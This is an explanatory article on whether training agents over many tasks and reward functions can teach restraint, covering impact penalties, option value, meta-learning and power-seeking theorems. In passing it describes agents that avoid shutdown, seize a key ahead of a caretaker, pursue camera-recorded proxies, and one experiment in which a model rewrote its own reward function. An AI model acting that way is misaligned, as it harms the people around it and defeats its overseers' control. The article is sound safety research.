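# Training agents on many environments and reward functions so that they learn caution and low impact

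## The idea and where it came from

A robot rewarded only for carrying a parcel across a room will probably knock over a vase in its path, because going around the vase takes longer and breaking it doesn't reduce the reward. AI safety researchers call the breakage a side effect, meaning a change to the world that the task did not require. Some of them hope to prevent side effects by training the robot in a wide range of situations. If it trains in many rooms, on many jobs scored in different ways, sometimes with people and other machines moving about, it may learn general habits of breaking little, keeping changes small and leaving other people's affairs alone. These habits can be called "restraint". The researchers hope that restraint would then hold even in places the robot's designers never imagined.

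The vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. The system that acts is the agent, and the world it acts in (room, parcel, vase) is its environment. The policy is the rule the agent uses to choose its actions, and in modern systems it is usually a neural network. During training, a reward function scores what the agent does, and a learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that the agent does more of what scores well. The training distribution is the range of environments and reward functions the agent meets in training, together with how often it meets each. The designer chooses this distribution, often without much thought. A distribution shift occurs when the agent later meets different kinds of situations. The AI laboratory DeepMind (2017) gave the example of an agent that trains in sunshine and then has to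 cope with rain.

The vase example comes from *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), where the robot is carrying a box. Adding a penalty for breaking the vase would cover only that one kind of damage. The robot might also short out a socket or damage a wall, and a designer may not be able to list every such disruption in advance. A reward function that covers one aspect of a large environment in effect gives the rest no weight, so an agent that optimises it will accept a great deal of damage elsewhere for a very small gain on the task. Amodei and colleagues also expected most side effects to be bad, because people have already arranged the room more or less as they like it, and an arbitrary change is more likely to spoil something than to improve it.

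### Writing the penalty by hand

The direct way to get restraint is to define impact and charge the agent for it. Taylor et al. (2016) put the question in those terms, asking which objective functions would give a system reason not to have too large an impact. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, brought most of the published proposals under one formula:

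R(s) = R_spec(s) − λ · d(s, b)

Here s is the current state of the world, and R_spec is the reward the designer wrote for the task. The baseline b is the state that s is compared with, usually the one the world would be in if the agent had done nothing. The function d measures how far s is from b, and λ ≥ 0 sets how heavily that distance is weighed against the task reward.

Each ingredient has caused problems. If the baseline is the room as the robot found it, the agent has reason to prevent any change, including changes that other people make, as Amodei and colleagues pointed out. A "do nothing" baseline assumes that doing nothing is safe, which is false for an agent driving a car on a motorway. It can also lead the agent to undo what it was rewarded for. In an example that Lindner and colleagues retell, the agent earns its reward by lifting a vase off a conveyor belt before it falls, then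 puts it back on the belt, because the vase would have fallen in the baseline and the penalty shrinks as the world gets closer to that outcome.

The measure d has to distinguish bad changes from harmless ones. If the controller of a chemical plant is penalized for the mass of its waste, it will prefer a reaction that yields a little poison to one that yields a lot of oxygen. One later measure, attainable utility preservation, is based on changes in the agent's ability to reach other goals, but someone still has to choose those goals. The penalty weight λ must be high enough to keep the robot from breaking the vase but low enough that it still acts. Designers often start with a high λ and lower it until the robot does something useful, but the range of good values can be so narrow that a single step takes the agent from inaction to damage.

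### Learning restraint from many tasks

In the same paper, Amodei and colleagues suggested learning the penalty instead, by training over many tasks. The penalty would then be a learned impact regulariser (a regulariser is an extra term that steers learning towards preferred solutions). A painting robot and a cleaning robot do different jobs, but neither should knock over furniture, and even a factory robot should avoid hitting much the same objects. If side effects are more alike across tasks than the tasks themselves are, what an agent learns about side effects should transfer better than what it learns about the job.

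They proposed to store those lessons separately. One set of parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) would hold what the agent had learned about its task, and another would hold what it had learned about side effects. A designer could then move the side-effect parameters to a new robot and train only the task parameters from scratch. Evidence that a regulariser keeps an agent safe on one task might also make it easier to show that the agent is safe on the next. For a first test, they suggested a toy world where the agent has a simple goal, such as moving a block, among many vases whose layout changes randomly every episode. The test would show whether the agent learns to avoid the vases without being told to. Eventually, the lessons about side effects would have to transfer to entirely new applications.

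The proposal is one paragraph long and leaves a gap, because varied training does not by itself penalize breaking a vase. If none of a thousand training tasks lowers the agent's score for breaking one, the agent will learn from every task that vases do not matter.

*Learning Shared Safety Constraints from Multi-task Demonstrations* (Kim, Swamy and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that infers safety constraints from expert behaviour. The algorithm looks for highly rewarding behaviour that an expert could have chosen but didn't, and infers a constraint against it. For example, a kitchen robot should not break a plate, whether it is making a sandwich or clearing the table. With demonstrations of only one task, the algorithm tends to forbid everything the expert didn't do, including many safe actions. Demonstrations of several tasks correct this. An expert who doesn't use the oven when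 making a sandwich will open it to bake, but breaks no plates in either task, so the algorithm can learn to forbid breaking plates and allow opening the oven. Kim and colleagues tested the method only in simulated control tasks.

Another reason for hope is that restraint may be easier to learn than a full list of harms to avoid. Arbital's *Low impact*, an entry in the online reference work where Eliezer Yudkowsky set out much of his thinking on AI alignment, describes a hypothetical powerful AI with the task of painting all cars pink. Its makers want pink cars and as few other effects as possible (in particular, no self-replicating paint). Teaching the AI a list of bad effects would be hard because the list is long and depends on human values, so no short description covers it and the AI would have to learn it piece by piece. The list would also fail once the AI could affect something not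 on it. "Have fewer side effects" may instead have a simple core that an AI could learn from a manageable amount of training.

Arbital offers this only as a hope, and most of the entry concerns the ways it could fail. Nobody had managed to write down the simple core. An AI could still be trained to make low-impact plans without a definition of low impact, but the entry considers that the more worrying option, partly because the AI's own understanding may shift. Suppose that during training the AI has a crude picture of cause and effect, in which most actions affect only a few things. It prefers the actions that affect the fewest, so it looks careful. Later it acquires a better picture, in which every movement disturbs the air and eventually the weather everywhere. By that measure, every plan has the same enormous impact, so the penalty is equal for all plans and no longer affects which one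 the AI chooses. A habit of avoiding fragile things might well survive this change, because it never depended on adding up total impact.

The idea seems to have no single founding paper, though *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* comes closest. Other parts of it appear in separate papers and forum posts. Kenton, Filos and colleagues (2019) wrote that agents would ideally learn about every possible danger by training in a wide enough range of simulated situations, but that this is often impractical because simulations omit some situations and differ subtly from reality. On alignment research forums, *Learning Impact in RL* suggested using a separate network to capture the agent's own effect on the world. *Teaching an AI not to cheat?* proposed practice on many games, each with a stage that punishes illegal moves. *Achieving AI alignment through deliberate uncertainty in multiagent systems* proposed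 confusing the AI on purpose, but acknowledged at the start that this probably would not work. *Multi-agent safety*, the post most directly relevant to habits, predicted that the most interesting behaviour of agents trained in rich simulated worlds would be behaviour that their reward functions do not directly encourage.

### A rule, a heuristic or a goal

Suppose the training works, and the robot steers round every vase in every training room. Different kinds of learning could produce this behaviour. The robot may have learned a rule about particular objects, such as to keep away from vases. It may have learned a heuristic, a habit that an agent follows because it worked in training, without reasoning it out each time. An example is going round anything that is not part of the job. Or it may have acquired a goal, such as a world in which every vase is intact, along with the ability to search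 through possible plans for one that achieves it.

In the training rooms, the rule, the heuristic and the goal all produce the same movements and earn the same reward, so the reward can't be used to tell them apart. They lead to different behaviour when the surroundings change. If a laptop is on the floor where the vase used to stand, a robot with the rule drives over it, while a robot with the heuristic goes round it. If a child runs towards a vase, the robot with the heuristic carries on with its parcel, because the heuristic concerns only its own path. A robot with the goal has a reason to block the child, or to lock the door before the child comes in. This is called interference, which means stopping changes that other agents or natural processes would have caused.

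Training may also instil a goal slightly different from the intended one. As long as a camera covers every room, a planner that aims for "no recorded breakages" gets as much reward as one that aims for "no breakages", but it has no reason to spare a vase the camera cannot see. Heuristics fail too, because an agent that goes round things out of habit does not weigh the vases against the fire when a fire breaks out behind a row of them.

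Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, distinguish habits from goals by a system's internal workings. They call a system an optimiser only if it searches through possible actions or plans for those that score well on an objective it explicitly represents. Behaviour alone does not settle whether a system is an optimiser. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but runs no search, because the search took place earlier, when a person designed the cap. They also imagine an agent that trains in mazes where every door is red. "Reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward there, and only a maze with blue doors and red objects of other kinds would reveal which one the agent had learned.

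### What reward does to an agent

In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Alex Turner, an alignment researcher who publishes as TurnTrout, argued against assuming that an agent trained by reinforcement learning has reward as its goal. Textbooks make that assumption natural by describing reinforcement learning as learning to maximise reward. On his account, reward strengthens the computations that led up to it. If a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can, the robot's network is processing the trash and the can just beforehand, so the press strengthens something like "when trash is in view, grab it". It does not strengthen thoughts about the button, because the robot had none. The robot may later learn what the button does, but by then it has habits of collecting trash and no habit that would lead it to seize the button.

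If that is right, an agent can be restrained without caring about its score. For caution to become a habit, careful actions must precede reward often enough and in enough different settings.

Turner argues that training selects for whatever accompanies reward just as strongly as it selects for pursuing reward. Turner was responding to the common reply that training selects for high reward and so must select for agents that pursue it. If an agent gets reward only at a goal, and the goal is the only red object, training favours reaching red things as much as seeking reward. The argument seems sound, but it raises a problem for anyone hoping to train a general habit of restraint. By the same logic, training cannot favour "spare what the job does not need" over "spare vases" while vases are the only things in the way.

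Turner confined his argument to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy directly from rewards without building an explicit model of the world to plan in. He also conceded a difficulty with the kind of broad training discussed here. If an agent trained on tasks as varied as solving mazes and writing sonnets has a thought about reward, every task can strengthen it, whereas the habits specific to a task are strengthened only in that task's narrow context.

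Hubinger and colleagues had reached a related worry with a small mathematical model. Let an environment contain N kinds of situation, each of which needs its own policy. The training process has a budget P of optimisation, in bits, where one bit halves the set of candidate policies. It can spend the budget on tuning habits, and must then divide the effort among N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of the budget on giving the agent an ability to search for itself, worth x bits in whatever situation the agent meets. Each situation then receives

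(P − f(x)) / N + x

bits in total, and the model assumes that training settles on the x that makes this largest. One more bit of search takes roughly f′(x)/N bits of tuning away from each situation, where f′(x) is the cost of that extra bit, and gives each situation a whole bit in return. As N grows the price falls towards nothing. Variety, on this model, favours agents that plan.

Hubinger and colleagues call it a toy model with many questionable simplifications. One that matters a good deal for restraint is the assumption that every situation needs a completely distinct policy. Avoiding other people's belongings takes much the same policy in every room, so training need not divide its effort among N situations to instil it. A shared habit of restraint could therefore form even in an agent that plans how to do its tasks. The model does not address whether the habit would hold when it conflicted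 with a plan.

In a later follow-up, Turner withdrew one of his 2022 arguments because of language models, which now drive coding agents. He had supposed that an agent knows nothing about reward early in training, when its main habits form. But a language model has read about reward before its reinforcement learning begins, so training can strengthen reward-seeking thoughts from the start. He now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely, but still predicts that reinforcement learning will not produce it spontaneously. As evidence he cites an experiment in which the AI company Anthropic nudged its model Claude, step by step, towards rewriting its own reward function. Claude did so in 8 of 33,000 trials. That figure covers only tampering, so it would not include a model that chose its actions for the score but left the reward function alone. The early reading may also encourage restraint,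 since a language model has read a great deal about how people treat one another's property, and reward could strengthen what it learned from that just as readily.

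## When varied rewards make restraint pay

Whether varied training rewards an agent for sparing a vase depends largely on what the agent knows about its reward function when it reaches the vase. Suppose that designers draw a reward function R at random for each training episode, and that the learning algorithm works perfectly, so training ends with the policy that has the highest average score over those draws. Real training falls short of this, but it does little to maintain a habit that loses reward even under ideal training.

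### When the agent knows its reward function

In most training the agent knows its reward function, in effect, from the start. Training on a single task fits the whole network to that task. With many tasks, the robot usually receives an instruction, such as "take the parcel to the blue door", that tells it which one it has. The policy can then differ for every R, and the average score is

Σ P(R) · V_R(π_R)

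Here P(R) is how often R comes up, π_R is what the agent does when R is its reward function, and V_R is the total reward that this behaviour earns. Each term depends only on the agent's behaviour under one reward function, so maximising the sum means maximising each term separately. If R ignores the vase and the shortest path runs through it, the best π_R breaks the vase. Adding a thousand more tasks like this doesn't change the best behaviour in any of them.

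Penalizing breakage in some tasks does not make caution optimal in the others. If half the tasks penalize breaking a vase, the best policy spares the vase in those tasks and breaks it in the rest. The agent has learned to read its instructions closely, which is useful, but it will still break the vase if a user forgets to mention it. A real network may happen to do better than this, because always going around objects is easier to learn than two habits and a rule for choosing between them. But each further episode on a task whose reward ignores the vase trains the network slightly away from this caution.

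### When the agent never finds out

Now suppose that the agent cannot see R. The learning algorithm still uses the score to adjust the policy after each episode, but nothing that the agent observes during the episode tells it which reward function it has. It must therefore follow the same policy π whatever R is, and its average score simplifies:

E_R[ E_π[ R(s₀) + R(s₁) + … ] ] = E_π[ R̄(s₀) + R̄(s₁) + … ], where R̄(s) = E_R[ R(s) ]

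On the left, s₀, s₁ and so on are the states the agent passes through, E_π averages over the ways an episode can go under the policy, and E_R averages over the draws of R. Because the agent can't see R, the draw doesn't affect which states it visits. We can therefore swap the two averages, and the average of a sum is the sum of the averages. This gives the score of π under one fixed reward function, R̄, which gives each state its average reward. So the best policy for a hidden reward function is the best policy for the average reward function. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025) adapt this result from work by Ramachandran and Amir in *Supervised Reward Inference*. They train a network to predict a person's reward function from the person's behaviour, and the result means that an agent does no worse by acting on an averaged prediction.

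Suppose a robot can save 2 points' worth of walking by breaking a vase. Of every ten reward functions in training, six ignore the vase, three penalize breaking it by 10 points, and one rewards breaking it by 5 points because somebody wants the pieces for a mosaic. The average penalty is (3 × 10 − 5) / 10 = 2.5 points, which is more than the robot would save, so it walks around the vase. If three reward functions instead penalize breaking it by 10 points and another three reward it by 10, the average penalty is zero and the robot breaks the vase.

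The agent learns restraint only if the existing arrangement of the room is worth more, on average over the training rewards, than the changes the agent would make. Variety does not ensure this by itself, and it can hurt. If the designers make the reward functions as varied as possible, by giving every state an independent random reward, every state has the same average reward, and the agent has no reason to prefer a furnished room to a wrecked one.

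Amodei and colleagues had this condition in mind when they suggested making the agent uncertain about its reward function, with starting beliefs in which most changes are bad. An agent that never resolves its uncertainty behaves exactly as if R̄ were its known reward function, so all of its caution comes from the assumption that most changes are bad. In a comment on michaelcohen's *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain* (2023), alignment researcher Rohin Shah made the general point that uncertainty about the reward makes a difference only while the agent can still learn something about it.

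### When the agent finds out later

An agent that expects to learn its reward function has a reason to wait before closing off possibilities. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization*, Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) analysed this situation as a game between an agent and a person. The person knows the true reward function R and announces it at a random step t. Until then, the agent knows only the distribution R was drawn from, and it cannot affect when the announcement comes. Similarly, a taxi driver without a passenger does well to wait somewhere with quick routes to many likely customers.

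After the announcement the agent simply does whatever is best for R. Turner and colleagues proved that its total expected score splits into a part earned before the announcement and a part earned after it. Leaving out a scaling factor, the score is

E[ Σ γⁱ R̄(sᵢ) for steps i before t ] + E[ γᵗ V̄(s_t) ]

The discount factor γ is a number slightly below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. V̄(s) is the score the agent could get from state s onwards if it knew R and acted as well as possible, averaged over all the reward functions R might turn out to be. (The formal definition of power is a rescaled version of this quantity.) So before the announcement, the best policy collects average reward while staying in states from which it could do well at many tasks. The benefit of staying in such states is called option value. If the announcement never comes, the second part disappears and the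 agent just maximises R̄.

The trade-off becomes simpler when the chance of an announcement is the same at every step. Call that chance q. Turner and colleagues showed that the agent can then treat the problem as an ordinary one with a known reward function,

R′(s) = (1 − q) · R̄(s) + q · V̄(s)

and a discount factor of (1 − q)γ. An agent that expects a correction soon gives most weight to keeping its options open, while one that expects to wait a very long time gives most weight to the average reward. A designer who knows only that the correction will take about 20 steps on average should set q to 1/20. The reformulation also makes the problem much easier to compute, because planning with hidden information is intractable in general and planning with a known reward function is not.

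A second task in the same world has the same effect as a late announcement. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues point out in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) that a robot that breaks the vase on its first task can't earn anything on a later task of putting flowers in it. This works only if the second task starts from the room as the robot left it. Training programs commonly reset the world after each task, which restores the vase, so breaking it doesn't reduce the robot's later reward.

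Suppose breaking the vase saves the robot 2 steps, each step loses it 1 point, and there is a probability p that a later task worth 20 points will need the vase. Going around the vase gives up 2 points for certain and gains 20p points on average, so restraint is better when 20p > 2, or p > 0.1. The best policy therefore spares vases if one room in five brings a task that needs the vase, but breaks them if only one room in twenty does, although the agent will sometimes lose 20 points as a result.

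The later tasks in this example only ever need a whole vase, so it may seem rigged. Suppose instead that the later task needs shards just as often, again for 20 points, and that the robot loses 1 point for breaking the vase at that stage. The robot's total, counting the 2 points for going round, is then as follows.

| | Later task needs a whole vase (probability p) | Later task needs shards (probability p) | Neither (probability 1 − 2p) |
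|---|---|---|---|
| Go round the vase | 18 | 17 | −2 |
| Break the vase | 0 | 20 | 0 |

On average, going round earns 39p − 2 points and breaking earns 20p. Going round is therefore the better choice when 19p > 2, or when p is above about 0.105, which is barely higher than before. The two kinds of later task do not cancel out, because the robot can break a vase whenever it needs shards but can never repair one.

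The result depends on the robot finding out which task it has. If it never does, leaving the vase whole and leaving shards are each right with the same probability p. Nothing then offsets the 2 steps, so the robot breaks the vase for any value of p.

### Irreversible changes and valued arrangements

These examples contain two separate reasons for restraint, either of which can protect a vase on its own. The first is that a later task might require the agent to undo a change, so it avoids irreversible ones. The second is that the average reward function assigns higher reward to the room as it is than to a changed room.

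Only the value of existing arrangements protects things that are easy to put back. If the vase is replaced with a chair, pushing the chair aside saves 2 steps, and pushing it back later takes 1. Even if a later task always needs the chair in its old place, the robot loses 1 point to save 2, so it moves the chair every time. In the meantime somebody may come in and find nowhere to sit, and no later task penalizes the robot for this. If the average reward function subtracts half a point for every step that the chair is out of place, leaving it there for more than 4 steps loses more points than the shortcut saved. The robot then either leaves the chair alone or puts it back promptly. Much of what people would like an agent to leave alone is also easy to put back, such as a thermostat setting or a door that someone has propped open.

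The line between reversible and irreversible changes is less clear than the chair example suggests. A robot can move a stack of papers back to a desk, but if it has shuffled them and nobody remembers the order, it can't restore that order. Irreversibility is also a matter of degree. Krakovna and colleagues note that rewarding an agent for being able to return to the starting state doesn't help when the agent is making an omelette. Once it breaks the first egg, it can't return to that state, so it loses no further reward by setting fire to the kitchen. Counting how many later tasks each change rules out distinguishes breaking the egg from starting the fire.

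Preserving options can also mean keeping things nobody wants. If later tasks are drawn from a broad random distribution, a cleaning robot has some reason to keep rubbish, because it cannot recover the rubbish after burning it. An agent that knows the household prefers clean floors has no such reason.

An experiment by Turner and colleagues gives some idea of how the two reasons differ. They compared an agent rewarded only for reaching a goal with a careful agent that was also penalized for changing what it could still achieve (the attainable utility measure mentioned earlier). Each agent acted for ten steps, and its score also included the reward an ideal agent could get from that point on under a reward function that neither agent had seen. In one of two small grid worlds, the careless route pushes a crate into a corner, where it stays permanently. The careful agent scored higher there on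 780 of 1,000 random reward functions. In the other world, the careless route bumps into a person pacing back and forth. The careful agent scored higher there on only 493, and the median difference in score was almost exactly zero.

Turner and colleagues were unsure why the worlds differed. Part of the reason may be that rewards drawn independently for each state put no special value on leaving the person unhurt. The careful agent could then gain an advantage only by keeping options open, and bumping into the person may not have removed many. When the hidden reward function directly penalised the side effect, the careful agent scored far higher in both worlds, by 472 and 495 points. This is weak evidence for the careful agent's own penalty, because its designers had built it to pass those two tests. The result does fit the view that random goals discourage irreversible effects but protect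 other things of value only by chance.

### Why training frequencies set the level of caution

Turner and colleagues stress that knowing what the best policy would do is different from knowing how to train an agent that does it. For agents with memory, though, *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) gives a good theoretical argument that ordinary training on many tasks moves towards the best policy. Meta-learning here means training a network on many tasks so that it learns to use its memory to adapt to a new one, without any further change to its parameters.

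At the start of every training episode, the program clears the agent's memory and draws a hidden task θ with probability P(θ). The agent sees only what happens during the episode. Among all training episodes that begin with the same history h of observations and actions, the share that come from task θ is P(θ | h), the probability that Bayes' rule assigns to θ given h. The agent can't tell these episodes apart, so it responds to h the same way in all of them. Its average score is highest if that response is the best one for this mixture of tasks. Bayes' rule doesn't have to be programmed into the agent, because the sampled episodes already contain the tasks in the proportions the rule gives.

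Ortega and colleagues demonstrated this with coin tosses. They trained a small network to predict sequences of ten tosses, with each sequence coming from a coin of unknown bias. After t tosses with n heads, an ideal predictor gives heads a probability of (n + 1)/(t + 2) on the next toss, so it needs to remember only how many heads and tails it has seen. When they plotted the trained network's memory states, the states formed a grid that closely resembled the one these counts would produce.

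The same argument applies to actions, except that the agent's behaviour has to improve during training along with its expectations. The end point is the Bayes-optimal policy, which has the highest average reward for an agent that starts with the training frequencies as its beliefs and updates them from experience. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) tested this claim on prediction tasks and on bandit problems, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown payoffs. The trained agents behaved like the Bayes-optimal ones, and their internal workings were similar enough for one to approximately simulate the other. These tasks are much simpler than acting in a furnished room.

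The agent's caution therefore comes from how often restraint was rewarded in training. If the vase is needed later in one training room in twenty, ideal training produces an agent that breaks vases, and it will go on breaking them in a house where every vase is an heirloom. The agent can use clues, but only ones that predicted in training whether the vase would be needed. It can learn to look for fresh flowers on the table if the vase was usually needed in rooms that had them, but it will learn to ignore the flowers if the designers placed them at random.

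Ortega and colleagues' argument assumes that training finds the best policy. They call this a very strong assumption, since success depends on the network, the learning algorithm and the difficulty of the tasks. The argument gives no guarantee for histories that never occurred in training or that run longer than any training episode. On those histories, the agent's behaviour depends on how the network generalises.

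An agent trained to maximize average reward may also accept a small risk of disaster. Suppose a shortcut saves 2 points but has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing 10,000 points. The expected loss is only 1 point, so the best policy takes the shortcut. The agent may also never see the disaster in training, since a run with 5,000 uses of the shortcut has about a 60% chance of not including it. Ortega and colleagues suggest making the agent sensitive to risk by changing the frequencies of the training tasks in response to how it performs. Designers could, for example, show the agent more of the situations in which it does badly. This would deliberately make the agent overestimate how common those situations are, and its caution would lose it some reward in ordinary rooms.

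They also ask what property the training tasks must have for the agent to end up with a certain capability, which anyone hoping to train restraint has to answer. In 2019 they knew of no adequate formal language for answering this question.

### Evidence in an inhabited room

The training distribution has to reflect the value of existing arrangements, but listing everything people value would bring back the problem that varied training was meant to avoid. One alternative is to infer what people value from how they have already arranged the room.

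Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, turned this into an algorithm. A robot enters a room where a person, Alice, has been acting for some time, and sees an intact vase in the middle of the floor. For each reward function Alice might have, the algorithm computes the probability that her actions would have left the room as it is, summing over everything she might have done. It assumes that she usually chooses the better action when it is much better, and chooses almost at random when the actions are about equally good. It then picks the reward function that best explains the state of the room. An Alice who didn't care about vases would often have walked through this one, so the intact vase suggests that she does care. The robot adds the inferred reward function to the one for its task, with a weight to balance them.

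Shah and colleagues compared the algorithm with simpler penalties in small grid worlds. Both the algorithm and the penalties kept the vase intact without explicit instructions. In a room with a moving toy train, a penalty for any departure from the initial state led the robot to break the train at once, because a broken train stays where it is. The new algorithm inferred nothing about Alice's wishes from the train's position and left the train running. In another world, the train needed a fresh battery to keep going. Two side-effect penalties penalized the battery change as damage, but the algorithm inferred from one missing battery and a working train that Alice wanted the train to run, and had the robot supply the next battery. Shah and colleagues were not sure they wanted robots to take on inferred tasks, since an inferred task might displace the one Alice had set.

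The algorithm failed when the vase stood far from any path Alice would have taken. She would not have broken it even if she didn't care about it, so the intact vase was no evidence that she cared, and the robot walked through it. When the robot did not know where Alice had started, it had to consider every possible starting point, including those from which she could have broken the vase on her way, and it avoided the vase again.

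An intact vase is stronger evidence that a household values it if the vase could easily have been broken. To illustrate with made-up figures, suppose half of all households value their vases. In a busy hallway, a vase survives the year with probability 0.9 if the household values it and 0.2 if it does not. Finding it intact then raises the probability that the household values it from 0.5 to 0.45 / (0.45 + 0.10), or about 0.82. In a locked attic, the vase survives with probability 0.99 either way, so finding it intact leaves the probability at 0.5.

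Shah and colleagues gave the algorithm the rules of each world and a hand-written list of relevant features, neither of which a robot in a real house would have. They also point out that the algorithm would not infer that people value things they did not bring about, such as the oxygen in the air, which is there in spite of human activity. *Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (2021) presents a deep-learning version of the algorithm and notes that if Bob's room is a mess because he is too busy to clean it, its state is a poor guide to how clean he would like it to be.

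An agent with memory might learn the same inference from varied training, without anyone writing the algorithm. Simulated people would have to arrange each training room according to preferences that also affect the agent's score. The state of the room would then be a clue to the reward function, and by the argument from meta-learning, training would favour an agent that uses it. If a program furnishes the rooms at random, the arrangement is unrelated to the reward. An agent trained for long in such rooms learns, correctly for its training, that the way people leave their things gives no information about the reward.

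### What the training distribution must contain

For restraint to be the best-scoring policy, and for it to cover more than one kind of object, the training distribution needs at least these features:

- In many episodes, the careless route is quicker or easier for the current task. An agent whose shortest path never touches anything learns nothing about touching things.
- Damage affects the score, either because the reward function charges for it or because later tasks start from the world as the agent left it, without a reset. The expected loss has to exceed what the agent saves by being careless.
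- The agent has to act before it knows everything that will count. If the instructions list every penalty, it can learn to be careful only where they mention one.
- Later tasks are varied and hard to predict, and so are the things at risk. If every later task needs a vase, the agent has a reason to protect vases and nothing else.
- Some changes that are easy to undo still cost something while they last, so that the agent has a reason to leave chairs and thermostats alone.
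- The worlds show signs of people who have lived in them and whose preferences count in the score. Some of what they value lies where they could easily have disturbed it.
- Some tasks require breaking or using things up. Without them, an agent that refuses to touch anything could score as well as one that can tell when damage is justified.
- Serious losses occur often enough for the agent to meet them in training, even if that makes them more common than they are in reality.

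## The same training can reward gaining power

Training that makes it worthwhile to keep options open can also make it worthwhile to gain more of them. Suppose a storeroom key hangs in a hallway and a caretaker is on her way to fetch it. The robot can get there first, but it loses 2 points for the walk. With probability p, its next task will be worth 20 points and will need the storeroom. Taking the key therefore gains 20p − 2 points on average, so the robot should take it whenever p is above 0.1. The same numbers made it worthwhile to go around the vase, but here the best policy locks the caretaker out of the storeroom.

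The robot has a reason to take the key early only because the caretaker might take it first. Otherwise it could wait to see whether it needed the key. Let r be the probability that somebody else has the key by then. A robot that waits earns 18p(1 − r) on average, because it makes the walk only if the task comes up and the key is still there. Taking the key at once earns 20p − 2 on average, which is more if p(1 + 9r) > 1. When nobody else uses the key (r = 0), taking it at once never earns more. When somebody else takes it half the time, taking it at once earns more for any p above about 0.18. This is a problem for the hope that putting other agents into the training worlds will teach consideration, since their needs can also give the robot a reason to take things first.

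Everyone in the household can use an unbroken vase, so a robot that keeps it intact to protect its own options protects theirs too. But only whoever holds the key can open the door, so a robot that keeps the key for itself can leave the household with fewer options.

### A definition of power

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, defined power as the average ability to achieve goals drawn from some distribution. The power of a state s is

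POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) · E[ V*(s) − R(s) ]

As before, E averages over the draws of the reward function R, and γ is the discount factor. V*(s) is the total discounted reward that the best policy for R collects from s onwards. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for the agent's current state, which it can no longer affect. An agent that receives 1 point at every later step collects γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ), so the factor in front converts the total into an average per step.

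Suppose each state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. In a dead end, the agent receives the same reward forever, so the dead end's power is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can either stay in its room or move next door and stay there, it picks the room with the higher reward, so the power is the average of the larger of two draws, 2/3. With a choice of k rooms, all one step away, the power is k/(k + 1), or 0.8 for four rooms. If the agent can enter the room next door but must step straight back out, the power is between 1/2 and 2/3 (about 0.59 when γ is 0.9), because the agent can collect that room's reward only every other step.

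These values depend on the distribution of reward functions. If every function in it gave reward only for being in the dead end, the dead end would have the most power.

The definition also shows how closely caution and power are connected in the game where a person announces the true reward function late, with chance q at each step. Rewriting V̄ in terms of power turns the reward R′ that the agent maximises before the announcement into

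R′(s) = R̄(s) + (qγ / (1 − γ)) · POWER(s)

With γ = 0.99 and an announcement after 20 steps on average, the formula multiplies POWER by about 5. The agent's score therefore directly rewards power, and each unit of power counts about five times as much as a unit of average reward. The formula does not distinguish power the agent kept from power it took from somebody else.

### Why most reward functions favour it

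The theorems concern agents that know their reward function from the start. Suppose an agent must go left or right, and cannot reach either side by another route. The theorem assumes that the states on the left can be matched with states on the right so that everything the agent could do on the left has an exact counterpart on the right, where there may also be further options. If a reward function makes left the better choice, swapping the rewards of the matching states produces one that makes right the better choice. Every reward function that favours left therefore has its own partner that favours right, so left can never have a majority among the different ways of assigning the same rewards to states.

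A second theorem covers agents that care only about their average reward over an endless future, which depends on the state or loop of states they end up in. Shutdown is a single final state, and staying on usually leaves many others within reach, so most reward functions make it optimal to avoid shutdown.

Turner and colleagues apply the first theorem to a room with a vase. Breaking the vase strictly reduces what the agent can do later, so optimal policies tend not to break it right away. The same mathematical result therefore gives reason both to hope that agents will show restraint and to worry that they will seek power.

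The symmetry has to be exact, which can give odd results. On the podcast AXRP, host Daniel Filan asked Turner about Pac-Man, where ghosts kill the player. If each way of ending the game leaves a different final screen, a player who stays alive can still reach many screens, and most reward functions favour survival. Turner confirmed that if every game instead ends on the same blank "game over" screen, an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward has no particular tendency to stay alive. He suggested analysing agents that discount the future slightly instead. He also described a case where gaining power wastes time. A person who can teleport to every place on Earth except one could spend a step upgrading the teleporter, but for most destinations going straight there is better.

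### Agents that are not optimal

Trained agents are rarely optimal, so *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) replaces optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. A way of making decisions is retargetable if changing its settings, such as its reward function, changes which outcome it brings about. Suppose Pac-Man can end up with a ghost, a cherry or an apple, and these outcomes have the values 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Two of the six orders give the ghost the highest value, and four give it to a fruit, which Pac-Man can reach only by staying alive. More generally, if each setting that leads to outcome A can be rearranged into n different settings that lead to B, with no overlaps, then at least n times as many settings lead to B as to A. The agent doesn't have to choose the best outcome, since choosing at random also favours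 fruit, but an agent that heads for the ghost whatever the values are is not retargetable.

Turner and Tadepalli then considered learning algorithms in *Montezuma's Revenge*, a game with locked doors and scattered treasure. DQN, an older algorithm, cannot learn to leave the first room under any of the reward functions they considered, so changing among those rewards does not lead the agent to other rooms. An algorithm that explores better, such as Go-Explore, can learn to fetch a sword from a distant room when swords are worth more than keys. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that better training algorithms will generally be more retargetable, and so more prone to produce agents that gain power. Training on many tasks also tends to increase retargetability, because it aims to produce an agent that new instructions can redirect.

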